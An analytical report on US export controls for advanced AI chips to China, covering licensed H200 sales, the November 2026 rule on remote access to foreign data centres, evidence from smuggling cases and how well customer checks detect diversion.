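In a larger study, the business-intelligence firm WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies (Costello, 2026). It found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers alongside continued purchases. Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, reports that Costello told the New York Times the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. But The Wire China notes that the records do not show whether controlled goods reached the military. It counts 540 requests for specific models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for the A100 and A800.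 Some of that period predates the chip controls, so the total is not a count of violations.

The chips that researchers find in public documents are a tiny fraction of the estimated total trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The 56 chips that C4ADS found are less than 0.01% of that median. Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain and covers a longer period than C4ADS's count, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

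Nobody can therefore estimate a national total from the 56 chips, because universities, unlike most buyers, publish their purchases and tend to buy a few chips at a time. For the same reason, the small total does not show that smuggling is rare. Thubron reports that Nvidia argues a few dozen second-hand processors would not power advanced military AI. That is a fair reply about those chips, but analysts also told him that a single server can help a laboratory adapt an existing model for military research.

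### What an exporter must declare for a licensed sale

Some chips can now be sold legally to China with a licence. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced on 15 January 2026 covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

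The exporter signs the certifications, but it has to get many of the facts from the Chinese company that receives the chips.

| What the exporter declares or supplies | Who knows the facts | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are not for military users or weapons programmes, and no Entity List party is involved or will get remote access | The Chinese buyer | Ownership records; procurement notices from listed institutions |
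| The buyer has procedures for screening customers who use the chips remotely | The Chinese buyer | A sample of its customer files |
| A list of intended remote users in, or headquartered in, China, Macau and six other countries | The Chinese buyer | Notices awarding contracts for rented computing |
| A provider that rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users | The provider and its customers | Very little that is public |
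| The site is physically secure | The Chinese buyer | A visit |
| The chips perform as described | The exporter | Tests by an independent laboratory in the United States |
| China and Macau receive no more than half as much of this computing power as American customers have | The exporter | Its sales and shipping records |

The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders. If the exporter neither provides the certifications nor commits to providing them before export, BIS goes back to its presumption of denial.

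The laboratory test is the most independent check in the table. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the companies involved, and it chooses a sample from each batch. But the test can establish only what the chips are. Checking who will use them depends largely on the Chinese buyer's own description of how it screens its customers. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but it doesn't say how often or which parts.

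ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns that the policy creates "certification risk" for exporters, which certify facts they may know only from the buyer.

### Using a university's purchase to test the declaration

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research related to military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. On 21 October 2026 it published a notice naming Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology as the supplier of two H200 chips for its management school, for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The Straits Times says the university "bought" the chips, but EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't confirm delivery or the chips' origin. The university and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters, which could not find contact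 details for the supplier.

The two H200s could not have been old stock from before the controls, as the four A100s might have been, because Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, more than a year after the controls began. By October 2026, some H200s had reached China under licence. If these two came from a licensed buyer, somebody broke the promise that no Entity List party would receive them. They may instead have arrived without any licence, since Reuters had reported the previous week that small quantities were reaching China by indirect routes. Nvidia could use a serial number to look up the original sale and tell which happened.

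The university has also rented H200s. In January, its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to eight-chip servers. If each contract covered one server running continuously, the price was about 11 yuan per chip per hour. The price in another notice, for the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, was 10 yuan for the H800, an older restricted chip. The similar prices make it more plausible that the service was real. The January chips were almost certainly not supplied under the new licensing policy, because no buyer had received any under it by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The notices gave little information about where the servers operated, so the servers may have been abroad.

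BIS could compare the winning suppliers of later contracts with the companies that have licences. It could then question a licensed cloud company that won a contract to rent H200s to Northwestern Polytechnical, for example. Thubron reports that Bloomberg found at least seven universities supporting China's armed forces or defence industry that had sought access to H200s.

The comparison would miss a licensed company that rented its servers to a reseller, which then won the contract under its own name. It could also wrongly implicate a company if the name match was mistaken or the contract involved different machines. The Wire China had a similar problem when it compared procurement records with Nvidia's published list of partners. It found that at least 23 Chinese partners had won bids from institutions on the Entity List since 2022, but the records did not show Nvidia products in every deal.

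### The licences that Congress published

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gave the public its first detailed look at these licences. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send to China, or 26 percent. Earlier that year, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reported researchers' estimates that the policy could allow just under a million H200s.

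Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

The Defense Department's list and the declaration about military users apply different tests, so being on the list does not by itself contradict the declaration. A company can be listed without meeting BIS's definition of a military end user, and the list does not itself prohibit exports. The department added some of the companies only after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent and Alibaba have both denied being military companies. A listing still gives BIS a good reason to ask what work a buyer does for the armed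 forces and which machines it uses for that work.

Far fewer chips were shipped than approved. The 11 May records list the shipments as "approved, not shipped", and in July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the committee that deliveries had begun but were very few. Sales seem to have grown after that. Inquisitr reports that H200 and related chips sold in China brought Nvidia $2.4 billion in one quarter. If all of that came from H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 of them, or 9 percent of the approved total. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

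### Whether to trust the declarations

The Bureau of Industry and Security presents its revised licence review policy as a way to sell chips to China "under controlled conditions". In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler argues that such sales will strengthen the American technology industry. A licence application also gives officials a buyer's name, a quantity and an intended use before anything ships, which they would not get from a smuggler. A large company such as Tencent has a reason to keep its promises, because it will want more chips later.

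Supporters of the process can also point to refusals. Nvidia told reporters that the review took more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said that approving about one chip in four did not look indiscriminate to him. But companies may have asked for more chips than they expected to get, so a low approval rate doesn't show that officials closely examined the buyers they approved.

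According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Each rating may have been right, but identical ratings don't help officials decide which buyers to investigate.

Two of the smaller companies provide the best evidence against relying on the declarations. BIS approved New Matrix, a Beijing firm founded in about mid-2025, to assemble H200 chips into servers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) recounts that New York Times reporters visited its listed address and found an empty office with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the management agency had no record of it. Chinese corporate records tied New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund on the Entity List, and two analysts thought the company might be a front for firms associated with the fund. The Insider's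 *NYT*, a Russian summary of the investigation, says reporters had earlier found an empty office at another company, Maginfra, which analysts connect with the restricted server maker Inspur.

Mast, the committee's chairman, calls both companies "fake" and suspects them of being smuggling fronts. Inquisitr reports that neither replied to CNBC's request for comment. The evidence about New Matrix does not fully support "fake", because the company appears in the corporate records that the reporters used. New Matrix could also have had an office elsewhere, or moved out after the review. Its ties to a listed fund do not make it a listed company. But it had permission to handle some of the most sought-after chips in China, and a company that assembles servers needs a workshop, so BIS or Nvidia could have asked where that workshop was.

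BIS told the New York Times that it reviews all applications carefully. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) puts the number of applications behind the approvals at 21, with an average of about 42,000 chips each. That is few enough to review carefully, and checking the address of every company named in them would take a few weeks at most. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to make end-use checks in China, but New York Times reporters only had to go to the building and ask at the management office.

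## The November 2026 rule on data centres and their customers

An office visit, like the one reporters made to New Matrix, reveals little about a company that rents its computing power, because such a company needs no building for the machines. Until November 2026, American export rules did not clearly require anyone to identify these renters. BIS then issued an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects comments and considers revisions. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

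The main addition is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply. BIS can also tell a supplier directly that a particular sale needs a licence.

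The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that rented computing power can train and run models that help to develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, because chips installed there have not been exported. As the rule is worded, a Chinese company could therefore rent computing power in Virginia that it could no longer freely rent in Malaysia.

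### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

BIS does not state the threshold as a number of chips. National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12 million. At eight chips per server, that means 95 servers, which cost about $27 million at the Earthmade price.

The table adds electricity, using the same power ratings as the estimate for the Super Micro case.

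| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip servers | Power for the servers | With 30 percent for cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 | 0.95 MW | 1.2 MW |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 | 0.60 MW | 0.78 MW |

BIS's 2025 guidance advised closer scrutiny of data centres at 10 megawatts. That would power about 1,000 H100 servers, with a combined TPP of about 127 million, more than ten times the new threshold. A data centre far below 10 megawatts can therefore need a licence, while a much larger one may need none under section 744.24 if it has few Chinese customers. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so each generation reaches the threshold with less electricity.

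This makes power records much less useful than they were for OBON. The question may now be whether a 20-megawatt site rents 90 or 100 of its servers to Chinese companies, and the electricity meter would show the same load either way.

The threshold is also based on computing speed rather than total computation. On a plain reading, a data centre would exceed it by giving a Chinese company 100 H100 servers for one night, but not by providing 90 for five years. In a year, 757 H100s would supply about 6.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A Chinese company could do a comparable run in about five months while staying under the threshold, but it would struggle to train the largest current models that way.

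The big known rental arrangements are far above the threshold. Megaspeed ordered 440 Blackwell systems under its agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, and their price suggests that each is a rack of 72 chips. National Law Review calculates that five racks of 72 B200s exceed the threshold. An order of 440 such racks would be about 95 times the threshold.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting work between their own buildings. BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be only digital. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve D:5 customers separate from the rest.

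Whether to count several small Chinese customers together is less clear. BIS's summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies", while its explanation of the new section refers to "an entity". Ten unrelated start-ups renting ten H100 servers each would together exceed the threshold, though each would use only about a tenth of it. A careful operator should add together the computing power it supplies to all of them.

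### Who must check whom

BIS expects an exporter to obtain "sufficient information" about how a data centre checks its own customers and to be able to provide that information, according to a note to section 744.24 quoted in National Law Review. The checks must cover whether anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS says this will keep companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

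The ownership check is wider than the licence test. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 20 percent of a Malaysian renter. The data centre should record the stake, but the renter counts towards the 12 million TPP only if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or if it is using the servers for such a company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted customers more broadly, including any company that Chinese persons own or control, but BIS's explanation of the licence requirement uses the narrower headquarters test. The stake is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but does not by itself require a licence.

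Suppliers must keep records of the data centre's checks, according to National Law Review. Exporters generally have to keep their records for five years. BIS could not test a one-page assurance that the data centre "screens its customers". A useful file would list each large renter, the capacity it rents, its owners, the registry extracts consulted and the date of the check. The supplier could then add up the TPP itself from the listed capacities.

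If a supplier ships without a licence, it must also warn the recipient that switching to the restricted use later would require one. The warning must include an instruction to follow BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance. This makes it harder for a data-centre operator to claim that nobody told it about the American rules.

However, the data centre makes money from the renters it checks, and the supplier makes money from the data centre it checks. A false list of renters would be easier to produce than the false leases alleged in the Super Micro case, because there is no landlord to call for confirmation. The supplier can reduce this risk by having an independent auditor compare the list with contracts, invoices and payments.

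### When a data centre will not answer

Law firms describe the effect of a refusal differently. National Law Review's second article says a refusal is a red flag that the exporter must resolve. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says suppliers "are presumed to know of a prohibited end use".

The note supports both statements, but each is incomplete. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier can resolve it before proceeding. If the supplier ships without resolving the flag, BIS can presume that it knew about the restricted use, and the sale needed a licence.

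This rule is stricter than the older guidance, under which an ignored red flag is only evidence of knowledge and officials must still argue from the facts that the supplier knew. Under the new rule, a missing answer leaves officials with much less to prove. The supplier must also resolve the matter before the sale, so it cannot ship the servers and collect the renters' names later.

The presumption applies whether the operator "declines" to give the information or is "unable" to. An honest operator may have promised its customers confidentiality, and its supplier would still face the same presumption as the supplier of an operator with something to hide. The operator can ask its customers for permission or let an auditor read the contracts and report the totals without publishing names. For a small site, an inventory of the chips may be easier and could settle the question. If the whole data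 centre and any linked sites have only 60 H100 servers, they cannot provide 12 million TPP to anyone.

The presumption does not make the sale impossible, since a supplier that cannot get answers can still apply for a licence.

### When the use changes after delivery

Data centres change renters much more often than servers change owners. The supplier's knowledge matters at the time of the sale, so the supplier is not responsible if a Chinese customer it had no reason to expect arrives a year later. Morrison Foerster explains that the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a licence before it starts providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, even if it had no part in the original sale.

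The duty covers chips installed before the rule existed. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value. BIS usually exempts foreign products that contain only a small amount of controlled American content, but not for this use.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says that those without one by then "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this period. Applying does not guarantee a licence, so an operator with a five-year contract also has to plan for a refusal.

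BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop's customers or videos for users of a social media app, because it says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption is hard to verify from outside because the same chips can recommend videos at one time of day and train a language model at another. Switching to training could bring the licence requirement back, but it would not change the number of servers, the renter's name or the address. The operator would need contract terms that restrict the work and some way of monitoring it, and the renter might reasonably object to an operator inspecting its software.

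### Licences for five countries and the United Arab Emirates

BIS also requires a licence for AI chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or other penalties.

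The country licence gives officials information they lacked in earlier cases. For a sale like the one ALX declared to Singapore, BIS would now receive the customer's name and address in advance and could send someone to check the address.

Sales to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country licence if monthly reports are filed, but law firms disagree about who must file them. Katten says the American-headquartered recipients must, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must. Morrison Foerster is probably right, because the requirement is in Part 743 of the regulations, which generally requires reports from exporters. The recipient will in any case have to give the exporter some of the facts.

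Before November 2026, a dishonest buyer had reason to hide a Chinese parent. In these five countries, the exemption now also gives it reason to claim an American one. A Delaware registration does not prove that the parent is headquartered in the United States, so the seller would need the same evidence of where the company is run as for any other headquarters. A genuine American company is still subject to section 744.24 if it rents enough computing power to Chinese customers.

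Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among the places that require a licence, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. The licence requirement is not much of a change, because the Emirates belong to group D:4, for which BIS had already required licences under the 2023 rules. Morrison Foerster says the new rule restores those requirements. Because the exception says "only", a sale to an approved data-centre operator through an unapproved distributor would seem to need a licence.

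Holland & Knight also reports that the rule removes the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, so sellers can no longer use the advance approvals that Mayer Brown suggested in 2025 as a clearer route.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI processor imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The disclosures would create a record that officials and investigators have so far had to assemble themselves.

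Figures for chip imports and power use are much more useful together. Suppose a data centre reports importing 10,000 H100 chips. They would fill 1,250 servers and draw up to 12.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the whole site uses 2 megawatts month after month, most of those chips are idle, still in boxes or somewhere else, and an inspector has a good reason to visit.

Officials could also compare the disclosed imports with customs records. Those records may name only a distributor, while the disclosure would link the chips to the place that is supposed to run them. In Megaspeed's case, a Malaysian official with figures for both imports and capacity might have noticed the gap earlier, if the data centres had reported honestly and somebody had checked.

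If the disclosures go only to the Malaysian government, an American supplier could still ask its customer for a copy, but would need the ministry to confirm that it is genuine. If the government publishes them, suppliers and researchers can do the comparison themselves. In either case, a data centre with all its chips in place and a plausible electricity bill could be renting all of those chips to Chinese companies.

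### An intermediary with a client in Hangzhou

The invented Malaysian cloud company from earlier ordered 300 servers in March 2026. In this example, the servers contain H100 chips, arrived that summer and serve a bank and two universities. In January 2027, one university leaves, and a software company in Singapore rents 120 servers. The software company, owned by two Singaporeans, says it trains AI models for business clients. Together, the 120 servers have a TPP of about 15.2 million.

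The Malaysian company checks the Singapore registry, finds the software company's two owners and asks where they got their money. The owners show that it came from selling an earlier business. The Malaysian company correctly finds no sign of a Chinese owner. But the software company has a contract to train a model for a firm in Hangzhou, and it will use 100 of the servers for it.

Those 100 servers amount to about 12.7 million TPP. Section 744.24 covers indirect access and computing power provided "to or for" a company from a D:5 country. Jones Day says this includes access used to train or supply models for such companies. The arrangement therefore needs a licence if the operator knows about it, even though no Chinese company rents a server, logs in or owns a share of anyone involved.

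An ownership check cannot find this connection because it is a contract between a supplier and its client.

| Fact | Who knows it | What a public record could show |
|---|---|---|
| The software company's legal owners | The company | The Singapore registry lists them |
| It rents 120 servers | The company and the Malaysian operator | Nothing |
| Its client is in Hangzhou | The company and the client | Usually nothing, unless the client announces the project or is a public institution that publishes its purchases |
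| It uses 100 servers for that client | The company | Nothing |
| The client will receive the trained model | The company and the client | Nothing before delivery, and perhaps nothing afterwards |
| The client's headquarters | The client | The Chinese registry, once somebody knows which company to look up |

Whether the job needs a licence depends on how many servers the software company uses for the client. If it used 90 servers for the Hangzhou job, their combined TPP would be about 11.4 million and the job alone would need no licence under section 744.24. Only the company's work schedules and usage logs would show how many it used. The operator can measure how busy the machines are but may not be able to tell whose model they are training.

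The operator's best chance of learning whom the software company works for is to ask it and write the answer into the contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers and operators to demand more information about their customers' customers, and notes that existing contracts for computing capacity may not entitle them to it. A new contract could require the software company to identify large clients, report changes and let an auditor see its records. It could also let the operator suspend service if the company refuses.

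Suppose the software company lies and says the client is a bank in Jakarta. The operator can look up the bank and call it on a number it found independently. If it does neither and just files the answer, its position is much weaker, especially if an engineer has seen project documents from Hangzhou. If it calls and an accomplice at the bank confirms the story, the operator has probably done as much as anyone could expect, even though the servers would still be training a model for a Chinese company.

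The American server maker has less access to these facts. If the Malaysian company orders another 100 servers in March 2027, it can hand over an accurate ownership report on every renter without mentioning Hangzhou, which it does not know about. The order needs a country licence, so BIS will also see the application. An official who asked what the software company does with 120 servers might learn more than the server maker, but would be relying on the same person to answer truthfully.

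### Objections from industry and China

The most fundamental objection is that BIS may lack the power to regulate a service. WilmerHale says the rule appears to claim more authority for the agency and departs from its older advice on computing services. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that power. Critics can cite this support as a sign that BIS lacks the power without the bill.

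BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". That argument is strongest for new shipments, because export law has long allowed officials to restrict goods according to how the recipient will use them. It is weaker when the chips have been in a Malaysian data centre for two years and only the customer using them changes. BIS has to treat that change as a transfer of the chips, although nobody has moved or sold them. Companies may find it hard to challenge this reading in court because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review.

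According to National Law Review, BIS now also says that its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China already covered remote access to data centres where such companies are the main users, with a 50 percent test. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". A supplier that relied on the older advice could now face questions about sales it thought were lawful. If Apex was the main user of a Megaspeed data centre, BIS might argue that supplying the data centre needed a licence even if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the published documents do not show who used the machines.

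Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold, although that limit counted purchases and the new one counts access by particular companies. Even a data centre with only a modest Chinese business may now have to show its customer records to every supplier.

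BIS itself seems to have had reservations about the rule. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will still have to decide the applications and investigate violations.

China has objected to American chip controls since 2022, accusing Washington of stretching national security to hold back Chinese companies. That complaint is easy to make about this rule, because section 744.24 covers every company headquartered in China, including a games studio or a hospital group with no military work, unless it stays under the threshold or runs a recommender system. BIS answers that the computing power itself is the risk, because a model trained for civilian purposes can also help an army. But a licence officer reviewing applications case by case can treat a hospital differently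 from a weapons laboratory, if the data centre's operator knows which of them is using the chips.

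## What a match or a mismatch proves across the cases

The hardest thing to learn from business records is who is using the chips. In the cases so far, investigators learned much more about names, addresses and money. The table compares eight of these cases.

| Buyer | What it or others declared | What conflicts with it | Available before the sale? | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
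| Janford Realtor | An order in a property company's name | No property deals, prosecutors say | Only the name, and only to its direct supplier | Federal investigators | Four arrests |
| Earthmade Computer | Users in Malaysia and Singapore | Payments from shipping companies; an email about 27 servers | No | Federal investigators | Owner pleaded not guilty |
| ALX Solutions | A client in Singapore | No such company at the address | Yes | A US export control officer | Two arrests |
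| Hao Global | False goods and recipients on shipping papers | Money from China; the wider network's pallets in a warehouse | No | Federal agents | Guilty pleas |
| Company-1, reportedly OBON | Own use, in leased data-centre space | Allegedly false leases | Yes, from the landlords | Super Micro's compliance team, then prosecutors | Three people charged, one guilty plea |
| Megaspeed | No Chinese owner, according to Nvidia | More imports than Nvidia saw chips; unclear control | Partly | US officials, then reporters | Entity List; no reported charges |
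| New Matrix | An office in Beijing | An empty office | Probably | Reporters | Criticism in Congress |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Unknown; licensed sellers must exclude Entity List parties | A notice naming a supplier of two H200s | No | Reporters | No reported action |

Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations or suspicions. OBON's chief executive denies involvement, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

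In most of these cases, reporters or people with legal powers found the conflict after the chips had shipped. The exception is Super Micro's compliance team, which put some shipments on hold.

The table can't show how often checks succeed, because it includes only cases where somebody noticed something. It leaves out any front company whose records all matched and whose chips nobody traced, as well as buyers that sellers quietly turned away.

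### How far records bear on each claim

A registry extract nearly settles whether a company legally exists. If the seller finds no entry after ruling out a misspelling or a trading name, the declaration is false. Finding an entry proves little else, because almost anyone can register a company.

Evidence about the customer's business is weaker, whether or not it matches the orders. Prosecutors have accused the owners of both Janford, whose name didn't fit its orders, and Earthmade, whose website did fit its orders. A match proves least when the customer is a reseller, because reselling would explain almost any order.

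A lack of space or power is much harder to explain away. A 2-megawatt site cannot run 90 megawatts of servers, so a confirmed shortage disproves the declared plan. Finding that the site has enough space and power shows only that the servers could go there.

A good registry usually shows who legally owned a company on the filing date, but it may not show who controls the company. That is why Megaspeed's ownership is still in dispute.

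No ordinary business record shows who holds a particular server today. Customs data and packing lists cover a shipment's journey, and annual accounts come out months after the year they cover. The best evidence of location comes from someone finding the machine. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. This is stronger evidence of diversion than any gap in import totals, because it connects machines in China with a sale elsewhere. It does not show whether the customer was Megaspeed or who moved the servers.

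Actual use leaves even fewer traces, because the contracts and usage logs that would show it are usually private.

No record can show, when the buyer signs, whether it will keep the chips as promised, so the seller can only consider what the buyer would lose by breaking that promise.

Timing limits all of these checks. A server may run for five years, but the buyer's owners can sell the company the day after delivery. If every record matches, the seller knows only that the order was plausible at the time of the check.

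### What a flag means when diversion is rare

How much a mismatch should worry a seller depends partly on how common diversion is, which nobody knows. Suppose, using invented figures, that a seller receives 1,000 orders and the buyers will divert 20 of them, or 2 percent. A check flags 80 percent of the diverted orders and 10 percent of the honest ones.

| | Diverted | Honest | Total | Share diverted |
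|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14 percent |
| Cleared | 4 | 882 | 886 | 0.5 percent |

A flagged order is seven times as likely to be diverted as an average one, but about six in seven flagged orders still come from honest customers. If the seller refused every flagged order, it would turn away 98 honest customers to stop 16 diversions.

A second check makes a mismatch much stronger evidence of diversion. Suppose the seller calls the landlord about every flagged order, with the same error rates as the first check. The calls would flag about 13 of the 16 diverted orders and 10 of the 98 honest ones, so 57 percent of the orders that failed both checks would be diverted. But this only works if the second check uses a different source. If one person wrote both the website and the lease, the two will probably agree.

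Dishonest buyers can also read BIS's list of red flags and prepare for it. The next table changes only how many diverted orders the check catches.

| Diverted orders that the check flags | Share of flagged orders that are diverted | Share of cleared orders that are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 14 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 30 percent | 5.8 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
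| 5 percent | 1.0 percent | 2.1 percent |

If the check flags 10 percent of fronts, the same share as honest buyers, the seller learns nothing from the result. If it flags only 5 percent of fronts, because their paperwork is tidier than that of real start-ups, then passing is slight evidence that a buyer is a front. Website checks will quickly lose their value, because a website is much cheaper to fake than a working data hall.

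Counting orders also understates the problem if diverters buy in bulk. Suppose each honest order is for 50 servers and each diverted order for 500. Diverted orders are still 2 percent of the total, but they contain 17 percent of the servers. The four diverted orders that pass the first check contain 2,000 servers, which is 4.3 percent of the servers the seller clears.

Checking a large order also costs less relative to its price. A thorough investigation costing $20,000 would be about 7 percent of the price of one server in the Earthmade case, but about 0.01 percent of the price of 500. A seller can afford to investigate every very large order, flagged or not. If it investigates only orders above a fixed size, buyers have a reason to keep each order below that size, so the seller should add together orders that share a payer, an address or an owner.

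### From a question to a conviction

Suppose a seller looks up the declared user of 100 servers and finds no company of that name in Singapore's registry. This is a reason to ask the customer for an explanation, but it doesn't prove the declaration is false. The customer may have used a trading name, in which case it can clear this up in an hour by sending a registration number.

If the customer does not reply, or sends a number that belongs to another company, the seller has a red flag and must resolve it before shipping. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* describes 2024 BIS guidance on how to do this, written mainly for goods going to Russia. Under the guidance, a company that decides to continue should keep detailed records of what it learned, how it verified the information and why it thought the customer's conduct was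 justified. If BIS has warned the company that a customer may have re-exported goods illegally, the company should look for positive evidence that the customer has stopped. BIS will treat going ahead with an unresolved flag as an aggravating factor in any later case, especially if BIS itself had pointed out the flag.

To establish knowledge, officials need evidence of what the seller believed or avoided finding out. Suppose a salesperson has also received a customer message mentioning a warehouse in Shenzhen, and the seller ships without asking about it. Officials could argue that the seller was aware of a high probability that the servers would go to China. Hughes Hubbard expected chip suppliers to look beyond their actual knowledge and resolve facts that officials might later treat as evidence of such awareness. The November 2026 rule makes knowledge easier to establish for foreign data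 centres, because BIS can presume it if the supplier never resolves a refusal to give information about renters.

To impose an administrative penalty, BIS must show that a violation more likely than not occurred, and for many violations it does not have to prove knowledge. A criminal conviction is much harder to get because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused acted wilfully, which generally means knowing the conduct was unlawful. They also have to prove what the goods were, that the export needed a licence and that nobody had one.

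The missing registry entry would help prove that the declaration was false, but not who knew it was false or where the servers went. To show those things, prosecutors in these cases have relied on bank transfers, phone messages, camera footage and a cooperating defendant. In the case about purported Thai buyers, Fortune (2026) describes an alleged draft pitch from March 2024 that sought partners to help move Nvidia chips to buyers in China and called the business "lucrative". If the pitch is genuine, it is evidence of intent, which a company registry could not contain. The charges are unproven.

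Hao Global's case led to guilty pleas, but much of the hardware, worth at least $160 million, may be gone. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that the authorities had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from the whole network, not just from this company.

BIS can act on much less evidence when it adds a company to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. This makes sense if the aim is to stop future shipments, but an honest company that is listed has to petition for removal and gets no trial to clear its name.

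### What the checks cost honest buyers and small sellers

In the invented example, 98 honest customers had to answer extra questions. Many could do so in a day, but a start-up that has to wait for an auditor may lose money. Suppose it planned to rent out 50 servers, with 400 chips in total, at $2 per chip per hour, and expected to fill half its capacity. Each month of delay would cost it about $290,000 in revenue. Its customers might meanwhile go to a larger cloud company that its suppliers already know.

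Small sellers have a similar problem, because investigating a buyer of five servers takes about as much work as investigating a buyer of 500. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made this kind of argument about a different rule, which requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced designs are controlled. It asked BIS to exempt prototype runs of a few hundred chips per design, saying that they were too small to support AI and that each submission was a substantial burden. In case BIS still wanted some control over these runs, the association suggested a limit of 600 bare chips or 10 wafers for each end user.

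The association represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules. But its reasoning partly applies to servers, since nobody can train a leading model on two of them. Any exemption would need a limit per user like the one the association proposed, or a buyer could get around it by placing many small orders.

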